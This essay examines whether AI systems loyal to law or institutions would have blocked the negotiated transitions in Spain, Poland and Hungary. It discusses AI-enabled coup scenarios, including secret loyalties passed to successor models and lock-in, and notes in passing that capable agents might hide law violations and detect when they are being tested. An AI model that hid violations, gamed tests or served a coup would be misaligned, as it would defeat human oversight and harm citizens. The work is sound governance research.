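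In January 2024 the justice minister, Adam Bodnar, informed the national prosecutor, Dariusz Barski, that he was not in office. PiS had brought Barski back from retirement in 2022 under a provision that, in Bodnar's view, had already expired. Dismissing Barski would have required the president's consent, but Bodnar avoided this by treating his return as invalid. In September three Supreme Court judges ruled that the return had been valid. The government ignored the ruling because the judges had themselves been nominated by the judicial council that PiS had remodelled.

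The Sejm went further in March 2024, resolving that three of the Tribunal's members were not judges and that public bodies which followed the Tribunal's rulings might be breaking the law. The government then stopped publishing the rulings, although the constitution requires immediate publication. Tusk's supporters had rightly protested when PiS withheld some of the Tribunal's judgments in 2016.

Tusk acknowledged in September 2024 that a "militant democracy" might have to take steps that some lawyers would consider not fully in line with the law. His government had a serious argument in each of these cases, usually that PiS had broken the law first, but there was no court that both sides accepted to rule on it. The Venice Commission, whose opinions are not binding, partly filled this gap. In 2024 it advised Poland against cancelling the disputed judicial appointments all at once by statute.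 In October 2026 it sided with the Sejm on the Constitutional Tribunal, saying that the president should promptly swear in the judges whom the Sejm elects and that, if he refuses, the law should let them take the oath without him (24kurier, *Komisja Wenecka*).

### What a procedure cannot secure

Tisza's critics say that it has abused the amendment rule, but even Sulyok agreed that the amendment removing him was law. In Poland, Tusk changed much less, yet people still disagree about who the national prosecutor is and which judges were validly appointed. The Hungarian government had the votes to follow the amendment rule, and this legal continuity made its larger change less disputed as law.

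It had them by luck, or at least by an accident of the electoral system. Legal continuity passes on a procedure but does not determine who will use it or for what purpose. In Hungary, the last communist parliament used the two-thirds rule in 1989, Fidesz used it in 2011 and Tisza used it in 2026. Poland's rules prevented PiS from changing the text of the constitution for eight years, but then protected the people PiS had put into office.

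A harder amendment rule might have restrained Fidesz. Spain's, for major changes, requires two-thirds majorities in two successive parliaments and then a referendum. Fidesz would still have had the majorities, because in 2014 it won exactly the 133 seats it needed, under an electoral law it had written. But it won those seats with 45 per cent of the vote, so a referendum might have been harder to win.

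## Proposals for AI that obeys law and institutions, and the fear that it would block change

In each of these transitions, people had to choose whether to carry out the law. Soldiers stayed in barracks, clerks counted votes, and Hungary's president signed the amendment that removed him. If AI systems take over such work, somebody will have to decide what they do when an order conflicts with the law. Several lawyers and AI researchers want the law to come first. The fear is that this would preserve whatever political order existed when the systems took over the work.

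### Rulers who need nobody's help

Even dictators depend on soldiers, civil servants and workers, any of whom can refuse to help. Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar start from this dependence in Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), which examines how a few people, or even one, could use AI to seize a state. They consider systems far more capable than those of 2025, which could outperform the best human experts at planning and weapons design and control robots that replace soldiers. They estimate that by 2030 an AI company could probably run millions or billions of copies of such a system.

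A leader could openly make such a workforce loyal to him alone. The head of an AI company could order its systems to build a secret loyalty into their successors, which would pass it on until it reached the army's systems. Or a few insiders could keep the most capable systems for themselves and use them to plan a coup.

AI systems might become openly loyal to a leader without anyone plotting it. In one of Forethought's scenarios, a government under military pressure rushes to buy robots to replace soldiers. The developers train the robots to obey both the law and the head of state, but nobody settles which comes first, so in some circumstances the robots carry out illegal orders. After a coup, the new ruler could use AI workers to defeat strikes, replace even his closest allies, and perhaps stay in power indefinitely, which writers on AI call "lock-in".

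Rulers with such AI soldiers could be nearly certain of obedience, and in the earlier numerical example that was enough to make them choose repression.

### Loyalty within the law

The fullest proposal for preventing this is *Law-Following AI*, a 2025 Fordham Law Review article by O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues. It is about AI agents, by which they mean systems that can do whatever a human expert can do at a computer. A law-following agent is loyal to its principal, the person or body it works for, but refuses to break the law on the principal's behalf. They call an agent without this limit an "AI henchman".

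In one scenario, a president who is losing an election secretly orders military AI agents to assassinate her opponent. AI henchmen would carry out the order, but law-following agents would refuse.

An AI henchman may obey the law most of the time, as a drug smuggler keeps to the speed limit to avoid attention. O'Keefe and colleagues compare such an agent to the "bad man" described by the American judge Oliver Wendell Holmes, who cares about the law only because of the consequences of breaking it. They want agents to behave as if they had what the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart called the "internal point of view", treating the law as a standard to follow whether or not anyone is watching.

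Human officials are also restrained by the risk of going to prison or losing a lawsuit. To show how this restraint could be lost, O'Keefe and colleagues imagine an American prison warden who forges a doctor's note to deny a prisoner medicine, permanently damaging the prisoner's sight. The prisoner could sue a human warden, but if the warden were an AI agent, he might have no one to sue, because the agent is not a legal person, the state is immune and the agent has deceived the medical staff.

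O'Keefe and colleagues propose giving AI agents legal duties, but no rights, and requiring developers to build agents that comply. Nobody would have to translate statutes into computer code, because AI systems can already read laws in ordinary language. The researchers would require agents to pass a test of law-following before deployment in sensitive government work, but they are much less sure what to require of private users.

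They also leave open which laws AI should have to obey. They care most about central parts of criminal law, constitutional law and basic tort law (the law on compensation for harm), and they think a duty to obey every law could be too burdensome.

### Doubtful cases

An agent also needs a way to decide whether an act is legal when the law is unclear. If it relies on its own reading, it may reach very unorthodox conclusions and unsettle the legal order by acting on them. O'Keefe and colleagues find it more appealing for the agent to predict how a court would rule. The agent would have to ignore improper influences, so it could not count an act as legal because the judge was easy to bribe or the president was likely to pardon everyone involved.

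But many rules that bind a government never come before a court. The method is weakest for these rules, which often include the ones a political transition would most need it for, those on how a constitution may be changed.

Relying on courts also gives judges more power. If one trial judge could change how every law-following agent interprets a rule, a single eccentric ruling would have enormous effects. O'Keefe and colleagues suggest sending such disputes first to a panel of judges picked at random from around the country.

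They do not think agents should always avoid acts that may be illegal. One reason, for which they cite the legal scholar Bart Custers, is that some disobedience is probably necessary for legal systems to develop. They leave open how much disobedience there should be, and whether agents or only people should disobey. This is a large gap, because an agent that breaks the law when doing so would improve it is no longer simply following the law.

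### Why the law instead of the developer's values

Developers could instead train an agent to follow ethical principles they choose. O'Keefe and colleagues prefer the law, partly because of the criticism of Google's Gemini model in 2024. Google had tuned Gemini to produce pictures of diverse people, and it drew German soldiers of 1943 as racially diverse. Many critics concluded that Google was building its employees' politics into its products.

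They argue that the law is more legitimate than the views of a few developers, because elected legislatures make it and independent courts interpret it and protect basic rights. People also agree more about what counts as a source of law than about ethics, and the law has procedures for settling disagreements.

O'Keefe and colleagues make this claim for "a republic", with the United States as their example. In a one-party state whose leaders appoint the legislature, the democratic part of the argument fails. The practical part still holds to some extent, because a dictatorship also has statutes and courts, and an agent could often find out what they require. Obeying them would make the agent's conduct predictable but not legitimate. O'Keefe and colleagues also leave room for agents to reason morally, and do not claim that following the law is always enough.

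Kazeev and Phan (2026), in *Position*, defend lawfulness on different grounds. They value the rule of law, meaning predictable rules that bind both citizens and the state, and say explicitly that this does not make every statute just. They treat lawfulness mainly as a limit on what AI may do. An AI should not fabricate evidence or help with bribes, but it need not carry out every lawful request.

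They also point out that most lawbreaking is selfish, such as fraud or theft, and not civil disobedience. That is surely true, but it does little to answer the fear that law-abiding AI would block political change, since even a small amount of disobedience by the right people can matter a great deal.

### What developers' own rules require

AI companies publish documents that describe how their models should behave. Anthropic uses *Claude's Constitution* (2026) in training its model, Claude, and treats the document as the final authority on what it intends Claude to be. Anthropic admits that Claude may not always conform to it.

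On political power, Claude's constitution appears to rely on legitimacy more than legality. According to Belshaw, in *Claude's Constitution and the trap of corporate AI ethics*, the document tells Claude to refuse to help anyone concentrate power illegitimately, even if Anthropic asks, and compares this to a soldier refusing to fire on peaceful demonstrators. In a dictatorship the order to fire might be legal, but the soldier would still be right to refuse. The legal scholar Kolt (2026), in *Superintelligence and Law*, notes that obeying the law is not among the constitution's "hard constraints", the limits it treats as absolute.

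A standard of legitimacy can therefore cover lawful abuses that law-following AI might assist, but somebody has to decide what is legitimate. In *Professor Yuval Shany discusses Claude's new constitution in latest article*, Shany finds many concrete examples and priorities in Claude's constitution, but also many broad principles in place of clear-cut rules. Klaassen and Schroeder (2026), in *The Code Is Not the Law*, object that calling it a constitution risks obscuring who holds power over the model and who is accountable for it. Kolt points out that five employees and several Claude models wrote it. Nobody elected them, and O'Keefe and colleagues make the same complaint about developers' values in general.

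Kolt suggests that governments could require the documents that set out how AI models should behave, such as OpenAI's Model Spec, to direct models more explicitly to obey the law. Forethought also recommends that developers' rules tell AI systems to follow the law. It adds that no single person should direct enough military AI to stage a coup, a safeguard that does not depend on how AI systems interpret the law or their instructions.

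*AI 2027*, a scenario published in 2025 by Daniel Kokotajlo and co-authors, suggests that in constitutional crises where the law is truly ambiguous, military AI systems should either follow their best interpretation of the law or stand aside and leave the crisis to human soldiers. O'Keefe and colleagues quote this passage.

Standing aside works only while there are enough human soldiers to take over, and it favours whichever side has more of them. If AI agents also ran the payroll and communications, their standing aside would amount to a general strike.

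### The blocking argument

The argument that obedient AI would prevent political change can be set out in steps:

1. Dictatorships often give way because officials, soldiers or citizens disobey, or because rulers fear that they will.
2. AI systems take over most of the work of officials and soldiers.
3. These systems reliably follow the existing law, and no crowd or appeal to conscience makes them hesitate.
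4. The existing law forbids the acts with which opposition begins, such as founding a party or calling a strike.
5. The lawful route to change requires the consent of people who benefit from the existing order.
6. Those people no longer have anything to fear if they refuse.
7. The existing order therefore lasts for as long as they want it to.

Kolt provides the best support for the fourth step. Governments now detect only some offences, because officials have limited time and attention. AI agents could allow what he calls "perfect enforcement", in which the authorities discover and punish even the smallest offence. He warns that this could end civil disobedience against unjust laws. It could also obstruct lawful reform, because people who wanted to challenge a law might be punished before they could make their case in court.

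The third step is doubtful on technical grounds. O'Keefe and colleagues stress that developers do not yet know how to make AI reliably obey any set of constraints. Kolt adds that very capable agents might hide their violations, and that models often detect when they are being tested. But an AI army that ignores the law unpredictably is hardly better for an opposition than one that follows it.

The argument depends on a historical assumption in its sixth step, that the people who can veto change consent to it only out of fear.

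The argument also isn't a reason to prefer AI henchmen. Rulers with henchmen could ignore their own amendment rules and any election they lost, whereas law-following agents would refuse to help them do so. Replacing human officials with law-following AI might, however, remove the ability to break a law for a good reason. Human officials can also break laws for bad reasons, so the loss depends on how good the existing law is.

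### Refusing and enforcing

The argument is persuasive largely because it treats an agent that refuses to break the law as if it also enforced the law against others. In the invented country whose constitution bans every party except the Party, such an agent would refuse to help found another party, but it would not have to stop people from founding one themselves.

| Situation | Agent that refuses to break the law | Agent that enforces the law |
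|---|---|---|
| Its user asks for help in founding a second party | Refuses, if the ban is among the laws it must follow | Refuses and reports the user |
| It finds plans for an illegal meeting in its user's files | Does nothing | Reports them |
| The police tell it to forge evidence against the organisers | Refuses | Refuses and reports the police |
| The leader tells it to conceal a valid vote to end Party rule | Refuses | Refuses and acts against the leader |

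The refusing agent is far less dangerous to an opposition, because people could still meet and organise without its help and it would not inform on them. But if the police owned the agent, they could tell it to list the organisers for arrest, if the law allowed this. A law-following agent is loyal to its principal within the law, so it would have no reason to refuse, and it would become an enforcer by carrying out lawful orders.

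Kazeev and Phan's agent does not have to carry out every lawful request. Adding moral limits to O'Keefe and colleagues' proposal could have a similar result, and they do not rule this out.

Whether an agent would block change also depends on which laws it must respect. An agent bound only by the laws against violence and fraud could help found a second party. But requiring it to respect the "central parts" of the criminal law is risky in a dictatorship, where the ban on other parties may be as central as the ban on murder.

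Some of O'Keefe and colleagues' ideas for implementing their proposal would also blur the line between refusing to break the law and enforcing it. Government AI agents might refuse to deal with any agent that could not prove it was law-following, and AI chips might run only certified agents. In a republic this would hinder criminals, but in a one-party state the Party would control the certificates, and the opposition might have no AI at all. O'Keefe and colleagues also expect law-following AI to reduce the need for policing and surveillance. A dictatorship would need less of both too, because the AI's refusals would partly enforce its bans.

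### Text, office-holders and principles

An institution-loyal AI system is ultimately loyal to laws, offices or constitutional procedures rather than to a particular person. Systems that fit this description could behave very differently from one another in a crisis, for example if seventy of an assembly's hundred members voted to end a party's rule and the party's leader declared the vote void.

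A system that follows the legal text checks the amendment rule and accepts the change because sixty-seven votes are enough. It would have rejected the same change with sixty votes.

Loyalty to office-holders doesn't settle whom an AI should obey, because the leader and the speaker of the Assembly both hold office and disagree. If its designers ranked the leader first, the AI obeys him, and in practice it is loyal to a person for as long as he keeps the post.

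A system loyal to constitutional principles might do almost anything, depending on whose principles they are. A system loyal to democratic principles accepts the seventy votes and perhaps the sixty, while one loyal to the Party's principles may reject even a unanimous vote as contrary to the spirit of the constitution.

Kolt sees an advantage in agents that respect a law's spirit as well as its letter, because an agent that follows only the letter will look for loopholes. He quotes the security researcher Bruce Schneier, who imagines an AI with the goal of "maximum profit legally" and expects it to find tricks that nobody understands. This is a good reason to respect the spirit of tax law but a bad reason to respect the spirit of a dictatorship's constitution, where a loophole may be the only lawful way to end the regime.

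Loyalty to the text of the law can also turn into loyalty to whoever interprets it. In the United States, the president can issue interpretations of the law that bind the executive branch. O'Keefe and colleagues leave open whether Congress could require government agents to refuse interpretations the agents find wrong, or whether that would intrude on the president's authority. If the agents must accept the president's interpretations, the president can change what they are loyal to without changing the law.

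Human officials usually disagree about such things, which makes it hard for a ruler to know who will obey. Kolt expects most AI agents to be built on a few models, so their judgments would tend to agree. Unlike the Spanish commanders who hesitated in February 1981, copies of one model would probably all decide the same way at once, and a ruler could learn their decision beforehand by asking one of them.

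## Would institution-loyal AI have blocked these transitions?

Nobody appears to have published a test of how a loyal AI would act in a negotiated change of regime. Writers on AI who draw on political history usually choose coups or famous acts of disobedience. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025), for example, compares a sudden AI takeover with the Chilean army's overthrow of President Salvador Allende in 1973. The comparison is about how quickly an established government can lose control, and does not address what loyal soldiers or officials should have done.

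The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel's March 2026 essay *The most important question nobody's asking about AI* comes closer. He expects AI systems to make up 99 per cent of the workforce in the armed forces, government and private business within twenty years, including soldiers and police. According to published notes on the essay, he argues that AI with a robust morality of its own could prevent catastrophes, as people have done by refusing orders. One of his examples is the East German border guards of 1989.

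Law-following AI might not have opened the Berlin border crossings as the East German guards did. On 9 November 1989 a party spokesman told journalists that East Germans could cross to the West immediately, although the regulation he was reading from still required them to apply for permission. Crowds gathered at the crossings. Harald Jäger, the officer in charge at one of them, opened the gate without authorisation after his superiors failed to give him workable instructions. An AI system that checked the regulation would have told people to go home and apply for permission.

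The votes in Madrid, Warsaw and Budapest did not depend on an official acting without authorization, as Jäger did, which is some reason to think law-abiding AI would not have stopped them.

### The reassuring argument

The argument runs as follows:

1. In each country, the old parliament replaced the old rules by a vote that those rules allowed.
2. An AI system loyal to institutions carries out lawful decisions, including decisions that change the institutions.
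3. Such a system would therefore have counted the votes, published the new laws and helped to run the elections.
4. The new rules were then the law, so the system's loyalty would have passed to them.
5. It would have gone on to protect the new order from anyone who tried to overthrow it illegally.

The fourth step has good historical support. Most of the Spanish policemen who had enforced the ban on the Communist Party kept their jobs after the party became legal, and stopped arresting its members. AI systems might adapt more smoothly, since they need not have the resentments that led some Spanish officers to plot.

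The first step is true only of the votes themselves, and some Spanish lawyers denied even that. It leaves out what persuaded the old parliaments to hold those votes.

The kind of loyalty matters at the second step. Suppose an AI system had run Spain's official gazette in January 1977, when the Law for Political Reform arrived for publication. The Cortes and the voters had approved it by the required majorities, but Franco's law of 1958 voided anything that infringed the Movement's principles. The system would have had to decide whether the reform was valid law, and "loyalty to institutions" would not have been enough to settle that.

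### Six decisions

The table shows how AI agents might have acted at six moments in Spain and Poland if they had done the work of the police, the ministries and the armed forces. It compares the three kinds of loyalty described in the previous section: loyalty to the legal text, to office-holders and to constitutional principles. "Principles" are those of the constitution in force at the time. The second column states the law. The last three columns are inferences about systems that did not exist, and another reading of the law would change some of them.

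| Moment | Law in force | Loyal to the text (inferred) | Loyal to office-holders (inferred) | Loyal to principles (inferred) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Illegal strikes, Spain 1976 | Banned most strikes, independent unions and unauthorised marches | Stops them and identifies the organisers | Does what the interior minister orders | Stops them, because the regime recognised only its own union |
| Vote in the Cortes, November 1976 | Required two-thirds and a referendum, but called the principles unalterable | Could accept or reject the result | Accepts it, because the king and Suárez want it | Rejects it |
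| Legalising the Communist Party, 1977 | Required registration unless the ministry suspected a crime, which was a matter for the Supreme Court | Registers the party, or asks the court again | Registers it on the government's order | Refuses, if the Movement's principles are still in force |
| Talks with Solidarity, 1988–89 | Banned the union, but not a meeting with its leader | Allows the talks and closes down the union | Arranges the talks | Allows talks that the Communist Party wants, but opposes a free union |
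| Polish election decree, June 1989 | Let the Council of State issue decrees, on a doubtful basis | Probably carries it out | Carries it out | Carries it out, since it helps the ruling coalition |
| Coup attempt, Spain 1981 | Required the armed forces to respect the Constitution | Refuses to join | Depends on which superior ranks first | Refuses to join |

No law obliged the police to open fire in Vitoria in March 1976, so AI agents loyal to the text of the law would probably have killed fewer people than the police did. They would also have stopped more strikes, because an agent that applied the law evenly could not have overlooked short stoppages or settlements outside the official channels.

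A text-loyal agent's response to the vote in the Cortes would have depended largely on whether it interpreted the law itself or deferred to somebody else. Franco's 1967 law had created an appeal, the *contrafuero*, against legislation that infringed the principles. The National Council could bring the appeal, the Council of the Realm examined it and the head of state decided it. By 1976 Fernández-Miranda chaired the Council of the Realm and Juan Carlos was head of state. An agent that deferred to these authorised interpreters would therefore have accepted the reform, while one that relied on its own reading might well have sided with Blas Piñar. Predicting how an independent court would rule, the method that O'Keefe and colleagues find more appealing, would have helped little because no such court decided these questions.

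Agents that respect the spirit of the law would have been even more troublesome. *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (Kolt, Caputo and colleagues, 2026) proposes that AI systems follow both the letter and the spirit of the law, perhaps by recognising the legitimacy of legal institutions. One purpose is to stop AI from exploiting "legal zero-days", a term borrowed from computer security for previously unnoticed weaknesses in a legal framework. Fernández-Miranda's argument that the unalterable principles could be altered used a weakness much like this, although a few other lawyers had noticed it too. An agent trained to leave such weaknesses alone in a democracy would need a reason to behave differently in a dictatorship, and the dictatorship's law would not provide one.

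An agent loyal to the text of the law would have found it easier to register the Communist Party, whose statutes were in order, than to tolerate it before it was legal. When Suárez secretly met the party's leader, Santiago Carrillo, in February 1977, membership was still a crime. Police agents loyal to the text would have had grounds to arrest Carrillo on his way out, while agents loyal to office-holders would have left him alone because the prime minister wanted to talk to him.

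The Polish talks raise the same problem over a much longer period. No law prevented General Kiszczak from inviting Lech Wałęsa, a private citizen, to a meeting. But Wałęsa was worth inviting because he led an organisation the police were supposed to have eliminated.

The June decree is unusual because obeying it helped the old regime. Agents loyal to democratic principles, which the Polish constitution did not yet embody, would probably have refused to let the coalition compete again for seats it had lost. Jaruzelski would then very likely have lost the presidency. Refusing would have respected the voters but broken a bargain that Solidarity's leaders thought was too dangerous to break. It is hard to say whether they were right.

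In 1981 a text-loyal army would have been much safer than the one Spain had, because no law allowed Lieutenant Colonel Tejero to take parliament hostage. Such an army might have doubted the king's orders, since the Constitution generally requires a minister to countersign his acts and Tejero was holding most of the ministers. But it would have needed no order to stay out of the coup. General Armada's plan, in which the captive deputies would vote for a government led by him, would have been more likely to deceive it. A system that checked only the number of votes might have accepted the result even though the deputies had voted at gunpoint.

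An AI loyal to office-holders would have done whatever the highest-ranking officer wanted, as the human troops in Valencia and Madrid did. This kind of loyalty looks harmless in most of the cases in the table because reformers already held the important offices. A year before the vote in the Cortes, the same AI would have served Carlos Arias Navarro, then prime minister.

The reassuring argument fits Hungary more easily. Its parliament passed a law on association in January 1989, two months before the Opposition Round Table formed, and its constitution had no unalterable clause. An agent loyal to the legal text could have tolerated most of what the opposition did that year. It would have objected to much more earlier in the 1980s, when the dissidents who later founded the SZDSZ were producing illegal magazines.

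### The illegal work behind the legal votes

The first objection is that the votes came at the end of years of lawbreaking. Poland is the best evidence for this. The government banned Solidarity in 1982, and the union had to survive illegally for about six years before ministers wanted to negotiate. Thousands of people printed newspapers, collected money and hid one another, which they could do partly because the police could not find everybody.

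A calculation with invented numbers shows how much difference better detection could have made. Suppose there are 1,000 underground groups, the police break up every group they discover, and no new ones form. The chance that a group survives for 72 months is (1 − *p*)⁷², where *p* is its chance of discovery in any one month.

| Monthly chance of discovery | Chance of surviving six years | Expected survivors |
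|---|---|---|
| 1% | 48% | 485 |
| 2% | 23% | 233 |
| 5% | 2.5% | 25 |
| 10% | 0.05% | Fewer than 1 |

The police could eventually destroy nearly all the groups by catching one in ten each month, so they would not need the "perfect enforcement" that Kolt describes.

Better detection would have mattered less for strikes, since 300,000 strikers in Madrid were already easy to see. The Spanish government didn't know how to respond to them, because mass arrests prolonged the disputes and shooting made them spread. Solidarity did not control the Polish strikes of 1988, so they might have happened even if the police had wiped out the underground. But the government would then have had nobody with Wałęsa's authority to negotiate with.

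Defenders of law-following AI can reply that an agent can obey the law without enforcing it, for example by refusing to print an illegal newspaper but not interfering with people who do. Such refusals would have been bearable in the 1980s, when people could do the printing themselves. They would be more restrictive in an economy where AI systems do most of the work, because an organisation without their help might be as badly off as one without telephones or paper.

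The reply is weaker where repression is lawful. It does not cover police agents, whose job is enforcement, and the law may require everyone else to help enforce it. Spain's criminal procedure act of 1882, still in force in 1976, required anyone who witnessed a public crime to report it and prosecutors to pursue the cases they considered well founded. Under such rules, an assistant cannot both obey the law and keep quiet unless its designers exempt it from the duty to report.

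Opposition in Spain survived partly because officials applied the law unevenly. The government tolerated some illegal parties, arrested members of others and changed its mind from month to month. Kazeev and Phan list selective enforcement, along with bribes and nepotism, among the practices that AI should not help anyone manage. That is sensible where the laws are tolerable and officials use their discretion to reward friends, but in Spain in 1976, enforcing the law evenly would have meant arresting members of every illegal party.

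Governments could give AI agents discretion, and Kolt expects that agents may eventually decide which laws to enforce, how, and against whom, as police officers and junior officials do now. Somebody would still have to set the limits of that discretion, and in a one-party state it would be the Party. Suárez's government might have told AI police agents to leave the communists alone in early 1977, whereas Franco's would have given them very different instructions.

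### Rulers who can test their soldiers

The second objection concerns the rulers' decision to bargain. In the numerical example given earlier, they chose reform because they were not sure enough that their soldiers would obey. Forethought's *AGI and Lock-in* gives reasons why AI could remove that uncertainty:

- Designers who understood how to give AI systems particular goals could make them more single-minded than people, who usually also want such things as survival or status.
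- They could test the systems in large numbers of simulated crises.
- They might be able to read the systems' thoughts directly, and so learn how they would behave in many kinds of situation.

Forethought gives these as reasons why delegating tasks to AI could eventually be more reliable than delegating them to people. The same features would be just as useful to a dictator. A government with AI soldiers could rehearse a massacre thousands of times to see whether any of them refused, which Franco's ministers could not do with the Madrid garrison.

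It is less clear that the old rulers in these three countries negotiated because they doubted their soldiers. Jaruzelski's army had carried out martial law in 1981, and his government started talks in 1988 mainly because of the economy. Soldiers could break up a shipyard strike, but they could not make the shipyard profitable or persuade Poles to accept higher prices. In Hungary, Moscow's attitude would have mattered whatever kind of army the country had.

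AI workers might therefore have changed the Polish government's decision more than AI soldiers would have. If machines had run the mines and shipyards, the strikes of 1988 would have threatened very little, and the government would have had less need for Solidarity's help with reform. O'Keefe and colleagues similarly argue that coups are less rewarding when an economy depends on many people who can refuse to work, and they call reliance on a diverse and imperfectly loyal workforce a significant safeguard against tyranny. If Patel is right about the next twenty years, soldiers and workers would lose the power to refuse at about the same time.

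The reply to this objection is that law-following agents would be certain to refuse illegal orders as well as to obey legal ones. A ruler planning an illegal massacre or coup would know beforehand that they would refuse. The Institute for Law & AI's *Proceedings of the 2025 Workshop on Law-Following AI* stresses this advantage over lawsuits and prosecutions, which come only after the government has broken the law. Such agents would have kept Tejero out of the Congress, and they might have been even more useful in Poland.

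The decrees that imposed martial law in December 1981 were unlawful even under the communist constitution, so an army loyal to the constitution's text would have refused to enforce them. Jaruzelski would then have had to ask the Sejm for a law, and he would almost certainly have got it, because the deputies approved the decrees in January with hardly any opposition. But martial law depended on surprise, and the police arrested thousands of Solidarity's activists before most Poles knew what was happening. A debate in the Sejm would have warned the activists, and some could have gone into hiding while others called a general strike. Solidarity would have gained perhaps a few days, which might have changed a good deal, but its members would still have been in danger.

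The reply doesn't help where the repression is lawful from the start. China's 1982 constitution let the government impose martial law in parts of a city, and the government did so in Beijing in May 1989. General Xu Qinxian refused to enter the city, but a law-following commander would have had little legal ground for refusing. Chinese law may not have allowed the shooting, so a law-following agent might have moved in and then refused to fire. But a ruler who controls the legislature can authorise the shooting in advance too, and law-following AI would give him a strong reason to do so.

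O'Keefe and colleagues recognise that the law can make immoral acts compulsory. They also consider banning or severely limiting governments' use of AI agents. This would answer the objection more directly, because rulers would still depend on people who might refuse. They take no firm position but are sceptical, since a ban would give up useful public services and other countries might not follow it. They add that governments may need trusted AI to supervise untrusted AI. Reserving some posts for people, such as command over armed units, would give up less than a complete ban, though there would have to be enough of them for their refusal to matter.

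### Where the veto holders refuse

The third objection is about countries where the lawful route exists only on paper. Portugal's dictatorship had a parliament that looked elected and a procedure for amending the constitution. In 1970 a group of liberal deputies proposed constitutional changes to restore basic freedoms, and the majority rejected them. On 25 April 1974 junior army officers overthrew the government. During the coup, a brigadier loyal to the government ordered a tank crew to fire on the rebels, and the crew refused. Portugal held a free election exactly a year after the coup.

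Every useful act in that story broke military law. Soldiers loyal to the text of the law would not have joined the rebels, and gunners loyal to it would have fired on them. Spain, Poland and Hungary do not rescue the reassuring argument from this objection, since they are in the sample only because their veto holders agreed.

Some veto holders can change their minds, however, so the remaining reply is that developers could protect peaceful dissent by design. They could build agents that leave people free to meet, publish and strike, and that refuse to list the organisers for arrest even when the law and the police demand it. The opposition could then keep up pressure until the veto holders saw some reason to use their veto differently, as happened in Poland between 1981 and 1988. This would still not create a lawful route to change.

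Where repression is lawful, such an agent has to disobey the law, so the design goes beyond law-following AI. In a comment on O'Keefe's *Law-Following AI 1* (2022), an early online version of the proposal, a critic argued that some laws are not worth having AI follow. O'Keefe agreed, and wrote that the laws could be chosen on ethical or legal grounds and could vary between systems. To defeat the proposal, a critic would have to show that the laws worth following are too few or too unimportant to bother with.

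O'Keefe's answer works even for a dictatorship. It would be worth making a police agent in Franco's Spain follow the laws against murder, torture and forgery, and the developer could leave out the ban on independent unions. But choosing laws on ethical grounds brings back the developer's values, which law-following AI was meant to replace.

An agent could choose between conflicting laws by ranking treaties above ordinary statutes. Poland had ratified the International Labour Organization (ILO) convention on freedom of association in 1957, and an ILO inquiry found in 1984 that the Polish government had violated it. This ranking would have given the agent a legal reason to refuse to enforce the ban on Solidarity. The Polish constitution did not specify whether treaties ranked above statutes, so the agent's designers would have had to decide. In Spain, the method would have come too late for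 the strikes of 1976, because the government ratified the convention only in April 1977, the month in which it legalised independent unions.

Existing models do not seem to protect dissent by default. Philosophy of Computing's *Blind Refusal* reports tests in which they were reluctant to help people evade or resist authoritarian directives. It also cites a separate evaluation by Andy Hall, who found that models were inclined to act on such directives. The post concludes that developers should train models to recognise when an apparent rule deserves no authority. These results count against relying on today's models, but they do not show that better training would fail.

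A harder problem is that the regime may choose the design. Franco's interior ministry would not have bought police agents that protected strikers, or would have had the protection removed. Such protection could still help if a foreign company controlled the systems, or if a democracy had installed them before it became a dictatorship. In the second case, the new rulers would inherit a police force that refused some of their orders. They would want to replace it quickly, and how long that took would depend on whether they could train new systems without the old ones' help.

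Elected governments may also object, because an agent that can refuse lawful orders leaves them less sure of their own police. According to the notes on Patel's essay, he writes that "one person's virtue is another person's misalignment." Tejero also believed he had a good reason to disobey. Allowing an agent to refuse only orders to act against peaceful people reduces this danger, because it gives the agent no licence to seize a parliament. This narrow protection would not have helped the Portuguese rebels, who needed soldiers willing to drive tanks to Lisbon.
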